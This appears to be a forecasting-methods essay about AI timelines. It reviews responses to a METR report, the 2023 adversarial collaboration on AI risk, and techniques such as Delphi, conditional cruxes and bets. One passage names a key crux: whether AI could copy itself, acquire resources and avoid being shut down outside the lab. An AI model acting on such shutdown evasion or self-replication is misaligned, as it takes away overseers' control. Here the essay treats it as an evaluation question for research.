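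Cotra's calculation might reveal an implication of METR's report that you had missed, and the commentators' trust in METR is weak evidence that METR deserves it. But this doesn't justify giving each commentator as much weight as the report. The AI Futures Project named its main source, which makes double counting easier to avoid, but a reader who sees only the headline date won't know what the forecast relied on.

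### The dissenters

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then had second thoughts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report is about the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028, which requires a step beyond automating AI research. People who expect a long wait usually doubt that step, because AI may need data from other fields that no amount of AI research can supply. METR's report contains no evidence about that step, so it shouldn't change their minds about it.

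In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli also disputes the 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power that trains models, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If AI lets them produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

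(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a multiplicative scale. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is under half. The distinction between labour and computing power matters for forecasts because a company can't keep expanding its supply of chips as easily as it can run better software. But if Anthropic bought the computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was indirectly responsible for some of the other 56%. Cotra's argument and this reply to METR both draw on Greenblatt's modelling, so the two sides are not entirely independent.

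In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), published on the same day as the AI Futures Project's revision, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. METR's finding is compatible with these views, since it applies to well-specified tasks.

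Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, 13 years after the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research. But he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, in a debate Patel published in late November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

In a round-up of reactions that includes a section on the many sceptics, Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI replacing the best researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome, but also thinks giving it no significant chance is a clear mistake. Mowshowitz advises against any plan that works only if AI arrives in 2027 or only if it doesn't.

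Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, raised an older doubt that is more about the community's habits than about METR. Valentine compared talk of imminent AI to an audio illusion in which a repeating tone seems to rise forever. Valentine accepted that AI had advanced, but suspected that in 2028 people would admit timelines were a little longer than they had thought and still insist that AGI was just around the corner. Valentine asks readers to reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in mid-2025. By then it will also be clear whether AI replaced the best human researchers in 2027.

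## Ways to keep group judgements independent and testable

The first and easiest safeguard is to have everyone write down an answer before anyone speaks, because once people have heard each other's dates, an organiser can't find out what they would have said otherwise.

### Private answers before discussion

In the nominal group technique, people write private estimates, discuss them, and then write new private estimates. The group's answer is usually the median of the second set. Members don't have to agree on a number, so a confident or senior person has less control over the result.

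The Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, replaces conversation with writing. Participants send in anonymous estimates with reasons, a moderator sends everyone a summary, and the participants answer again. *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (Green, Armstrong and Graefe, 2007) recommends Delphi but warns that participants may still conform to the group.

Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, tested these methods on 227 students in 44 small groups, with 11 groups using each method. In the prediction markets, students traded contracts that paid out according to the right answer, so the final price served as the group's estimate. Every group answered the same ten factual questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or over in 2000, given that 4.1% were in 1900.

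| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Significant differences from meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 | |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | Worse on three questions |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | Better on one, worse on one |
| Delphi | 5.62 | Better on two |

Delphi's average error was 22% smaller than that of meetings, but the overall differences between the four methods could be due to chance. Earlier research also favoured Delphi. In a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, it beat unstructured discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

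Graefe and Armstrong also compared each method with a simple average of the students' estimates from before they interacted. Only Delphi was significantly better, and the gain was modest. The students probably had much the same information, so they had little to tell each other. People who follow AI through the same papers and benchmarks are in a similar position. An organiser with very little time could therefore collect private answers, average them and skip the discussion.

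Structured methods may help more when group members know different things or when their boss is present, but the experiment tested neither situation. It also used questions with known answers, which are easier than forecasts.

The students liked nominal groups best. They were least confident in the answers from ordinary meetings and most confident in those from Delphi, even though Delphi participants reported the most disagreement. Nominal groups have to meet, while Delphi needs a moderator and people willing to answer more than once. With either method, the organiser should publish both the first and last answers, because only the first are independent of the discussion.

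### Two estimates and the names behind them

Collecting answers privately does little to keep them independent if people have already adopted someone else's date. An organiser can therefore ask each person for two estimates, an independent impression and an all-things-considered view that also allows for what other people think.

In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander gave two estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. The first, 33%, came from Alexander's own reading of the arguments. The second, between 20% and 25%, was a reluctant adjustment toward the results of the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters had said 0.4% and specialists 3%. Anyone who averaged the second estimate with the tournament's results would count the tournament twice. To prevent this, Alexander suggested acting on expert opinion while keeping one's own estimate intact.

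Suppose four people estimate the chance of human-level AI by 2035. Ana is well known, and each of the others moves halfway towards Ana's number:

| Person | Independent impression | All-things-considered view |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 60% |
| Ben | 20% | 40% |
| Chloe | 10% | 35% |
| Dev | 30% | 45% |
| Average | 30% | 45% |

Ana's judgement makes up a quarter of the first average but five-eighths of the second, because it also makes up half of each of the other three answers. The second column would mislead Ana too, because the other three seem to average 40%, fairly close to Ana's 60%, when their own readings of the evidence average 20%.

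If Ana is the best informed, an organiser can give Ana's answer extra weight, but should choose that weight openly and apply it once, to the first column.

People with no impression of their own can name their source. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests saying, for example, that you defer to Ajeya Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. You could also say that you spent half an hour putting your own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, but haven't checked its assumptions. In the second case, an organiser should record that only the inputs were independent.

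All this takes only a few extra lines on a form, but the answers will be imperfect, because someone who has discussed AI with colleagues for ten years can't work out what they would have believed without those conversations.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Independent estimates show how much people disagree, but not why. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would settle the matter.

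The Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It followed the 2022 tournament, in which four months of discussion had hardly changed either side's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025). The collaboration's 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants included AI safety researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

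The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

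The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Debate may not have caused even these small changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. The groups also agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics' median estimate of the year when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

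Such small changes of mind may be common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in other collaborations. When asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What would and would not settle the disagreement

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events that would change somebody's mind, and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolve by the end of 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability they would give to catastrophe if the event happened.

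The most promising crux was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with one sceptic, at 0.2%, and one concerned participant, at 22.9%. The gap between them is 22.7 percentage points. It would widen to 30.3 points if METR found these abilities, because the concerned participant would become much more worried, and narrow to 19.2 if METR did not. The pair's combined estimate gave the finding a 22% chance, so the expected gap is:

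(22% × 30.3) + (78% × 19.2) = 21.6 points

Eight weeks of searching had therefore produced a question whose answer would be expected to close about 5% of the gap.

Some popular topics were even less informative. The median member of each group would not change their estimate if the American economy grew by 4% a year, if the government required AI to be tested before release, or if AI systems wrote successful apps and academic articles by themselves.

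Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether well-known safety researchers would become less worried, though this would not affect the median sceptic's view. These are poor tests if members of each group share the same errors, since they might all change their minds for the same bad reason.

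One of the events the participants forecast appears to have happened already. They estimated the chance that, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize Problem, the Collatz conjecture or one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems. The median concerned participant said 10% and the median sceptic 20%. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Under the project's rules, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy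 decides whether the key pieces of a solution came from prompting an AI.

Both groups had thought such a solution unlikely, but it does little to settle their dispute. In 2023 the median concerned participant expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AI solved such a problem and at about 24% if it did not. The median sceptic expected to put it at 0.12% and 0.10%, respectively.

Nobody can settle other questions until around 2030. For one of these, participants estimated the probability that an AI system would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters on 100 questions in 2030. The median was 33% in the concerned group and 19% among the sceptics. Several others depend on polls or expert panels that will take place around that year.

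### Committing in advance to what would change your mind

A group estimating dates can use the same technique. The organiser picks an event whose outcome will be known within a year or two, and everyone gives three numbers: the chance of the event, their long-range forecast if it happens, and their long-range forecast if it doesn't.

Suppose two camps disagree about human-level AI by 2035. The short-range question is whether, by the end of 2027, METR will report an AI that completes 40-hour software tasks 80% of the time:

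| | Early camp | Late camp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human-level AI by 2035, as of now | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Chance that METR reports such an AI | 80% | 40% | |
| Human-level AI by 2035 if it does | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| Human-level AI by 2035 if it doesn't | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

This is a good question because either answer narrows the gap. The camps also expect different answers, so one of them will earn a better score. If the late camp had said 20% in both cases, everyone would know in advance that its members didn't consider the benchmark relevant.

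To be consistent, a person's present forecast must equal the average of their two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome. For the early camp, (80% × 80%) + (20% × 30%) = 70%, which matches their present forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues discarded 13 answers, or 2% of the total, because the numbers were incoherent.

The same rule limits how much people with extreme views can expect to learn. Someone who gives emulation a 1% chance of coming first can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise that estimate to 10% or higher. Most short-range questions will therefore look unimportant to them, even if one of the answers would change their mind completely.

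Commitments of this kind are also less firm than they look. In the 2023 project, concerned participants spent about ten minutes considering what they would think if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. Their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe was then 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disasters. Some may have decided that early disasters would frighten governments into acting. The concerned participants also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates that spring because of the political response to AI.

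An organiser should give people time to think and ask them to explain each number in a sentence. Once the answer is known, everyone should forecast again, and the organiser should publish what the forecasters had said they would do alongside what they did.

### Bets, and when they stop working

A bet gives people a reason to state what they really believe. If Ana gives human-level AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and Ben gives it 20%, both expect to profit from a $100 bet at even odds.

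But Ana may not be able to enjoy her winnings. If AI makes everyone rich, another $100 will hardly matter, and if it kills everyone, nobody can collect. She could then lose money but gain nothing useful, so she might refuse the bet even if she believes that AI is likely.

They could reverse the order of payment. Ben gives Ana $100 now, and Ana repays a larger sum at the end of 2035 if human-level AI hasn't arrived. Ana thinks there is a 40% chance of having to repay, so Ana expects to gain if the repayment is below $250. Ben thinks the chance is 80%, so Ben expects to gain if it is above $125.

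Interest makes the deal harder. At 5% a year, Ben's $100 would grow to about $155 in nine years, so Ben would now need a repayment of at least $194. But if a bank would lend Ana the money at 5%, she would owe only $155 and should borrow there instead. The bet makes sense only if a bank would charge Ana a considerably higher interest rate than Ben can earn on savings. Ben also has to trust Ana to pay after nine years.

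Forecasts of small probabilities are also hard to test. If humanity survives until 2100, the superforecasters who put AI extinction at 0.4% will look barely more accurate than the specialists who put it at 3%, because the two groups gave survival chances of 99.6% and 97%. According to Alexander, the 2022 tournament's organisers mostly paid for other things, including persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of smaller events that might precede a catastrophe. They also paid participants for guessing what other people would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. This method allows payment long before the event, but a group that shares an error can still score very well.

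Prediction markets, which let many people bet at once, did as well as Delphi on long-term forecasting problems in a field experiment described in *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*. But the students in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment found markets by far the hardest method to use. Prices are also easy to misread. In 2008 a financial journalist saw a price that implied an 80% chance of a government bailout and reported that 80% of the traders expected one.

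For AI timelines, bets on the short-range questions are the most practical. Ana and Ben could bet on METR's results for 2027, since money will probably still be useful to both of them then.

### A new poll of 35 people

An organiser who wanted to repeat the 2011 Oxford poll with 35 people could combine most of these steps in one afternoon. The form would define human-level AI and whole-brain emulation, count neuromorphic AI as AI, and tell people to allow for wars, treaties and halts to research. It would have five questions:

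1. What is the chance that, by the end of 2100, AI comes first, emulation comes first, or neither arrives? The three answers must add up to 100%.
2. By what years is human-level AI 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist? ("Never" is a valid answer.)
3. By what years would emulation be 10%, 50% and 90% likely if human-level AI had not arrived?
4. What were your answers to the first three questions before you allowed for other people's views? Whose views did you allow for, and how much weight did you give each of them? (Leave the first part blank if you have no impression of your own.)
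5. What is the chance of each short-range event listed below, and what would you say to question 1 if it happened, and if it didn't?

The first question replaces the Oxford poll's instruction to circle the most likely route. The third is included because the order of arrival depends on how soon emulation could arrive without advanced AI's help. All the questions are about events rather than how much of the group will agree, so the organiser can report the answers as probabilities.

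The definitions need testing on a few people beforehand. After the Forecasting Research Institute published its summary of the 2023 project, one reader complained about its focus on extinction. The reader thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, but otherwise agreed with the concerned group.

One short-range event could be METR's 40-hour result. Another could be whether any simulation based on a fly's wiring meets the criteria used by Minnick and colleagues on at least 12 of 15 known pathways by the end of 2028. Their own fly simulation met them on seven.

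The organiser would then proceed in this order:

1. Publish the form, the list of people invited and the rule for combining answers.
2. Collect everyone's written answers before the first talk, and lock them.
3. Show the group the anonymous answers, with a reason for each.
4. Pair people from opposite ends of the range. Each summarises the other's view, and together they may propose one more short-range event.
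5. Collect a second set of private answers, including forecasts for any new events.
6. Let anyone who wants to bet on the short-range events do so.

The published report could be a single page with the full anonymous data attached. With invented figures, its main table might look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Invited, answered | 50, 35 |
| Had an independent impression | 21 |
| Emulation first: independent impressions of those 21 | Average 9%, middle half 2% to 12% |
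| Emulation first: all-things-considered views of all 35, before discussion | Average 4%, middle half 1% to 5% |
| The same, after discussion | Average 5%, middle half 2% to 6% |
| Sources of the other 14 | Nine named the same forecaster, five named Metaculus |
| Fly simulation meets the criteria on 12 pathways by the end of 2028 | 40% likely (the 21 with their own impressions) |
| Emulation first, if it does and if it doesn't | 15% and 5% (the same 21) |

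In this example, the headline figure should be 9% from 21 people. The whole group would act on the 4%, but that figure counts the views of one forecaster and one website many times. The organiser could add those two sources to the 21 impressions, counting each once.

At the start of 2029, the organiser would publish the results of the short-range questions and send the same form to the same 35 people. If the fly simulation had succeeded and the 21 still put emulation at 9%, they would have to explain why they hadn't moved to 15%.
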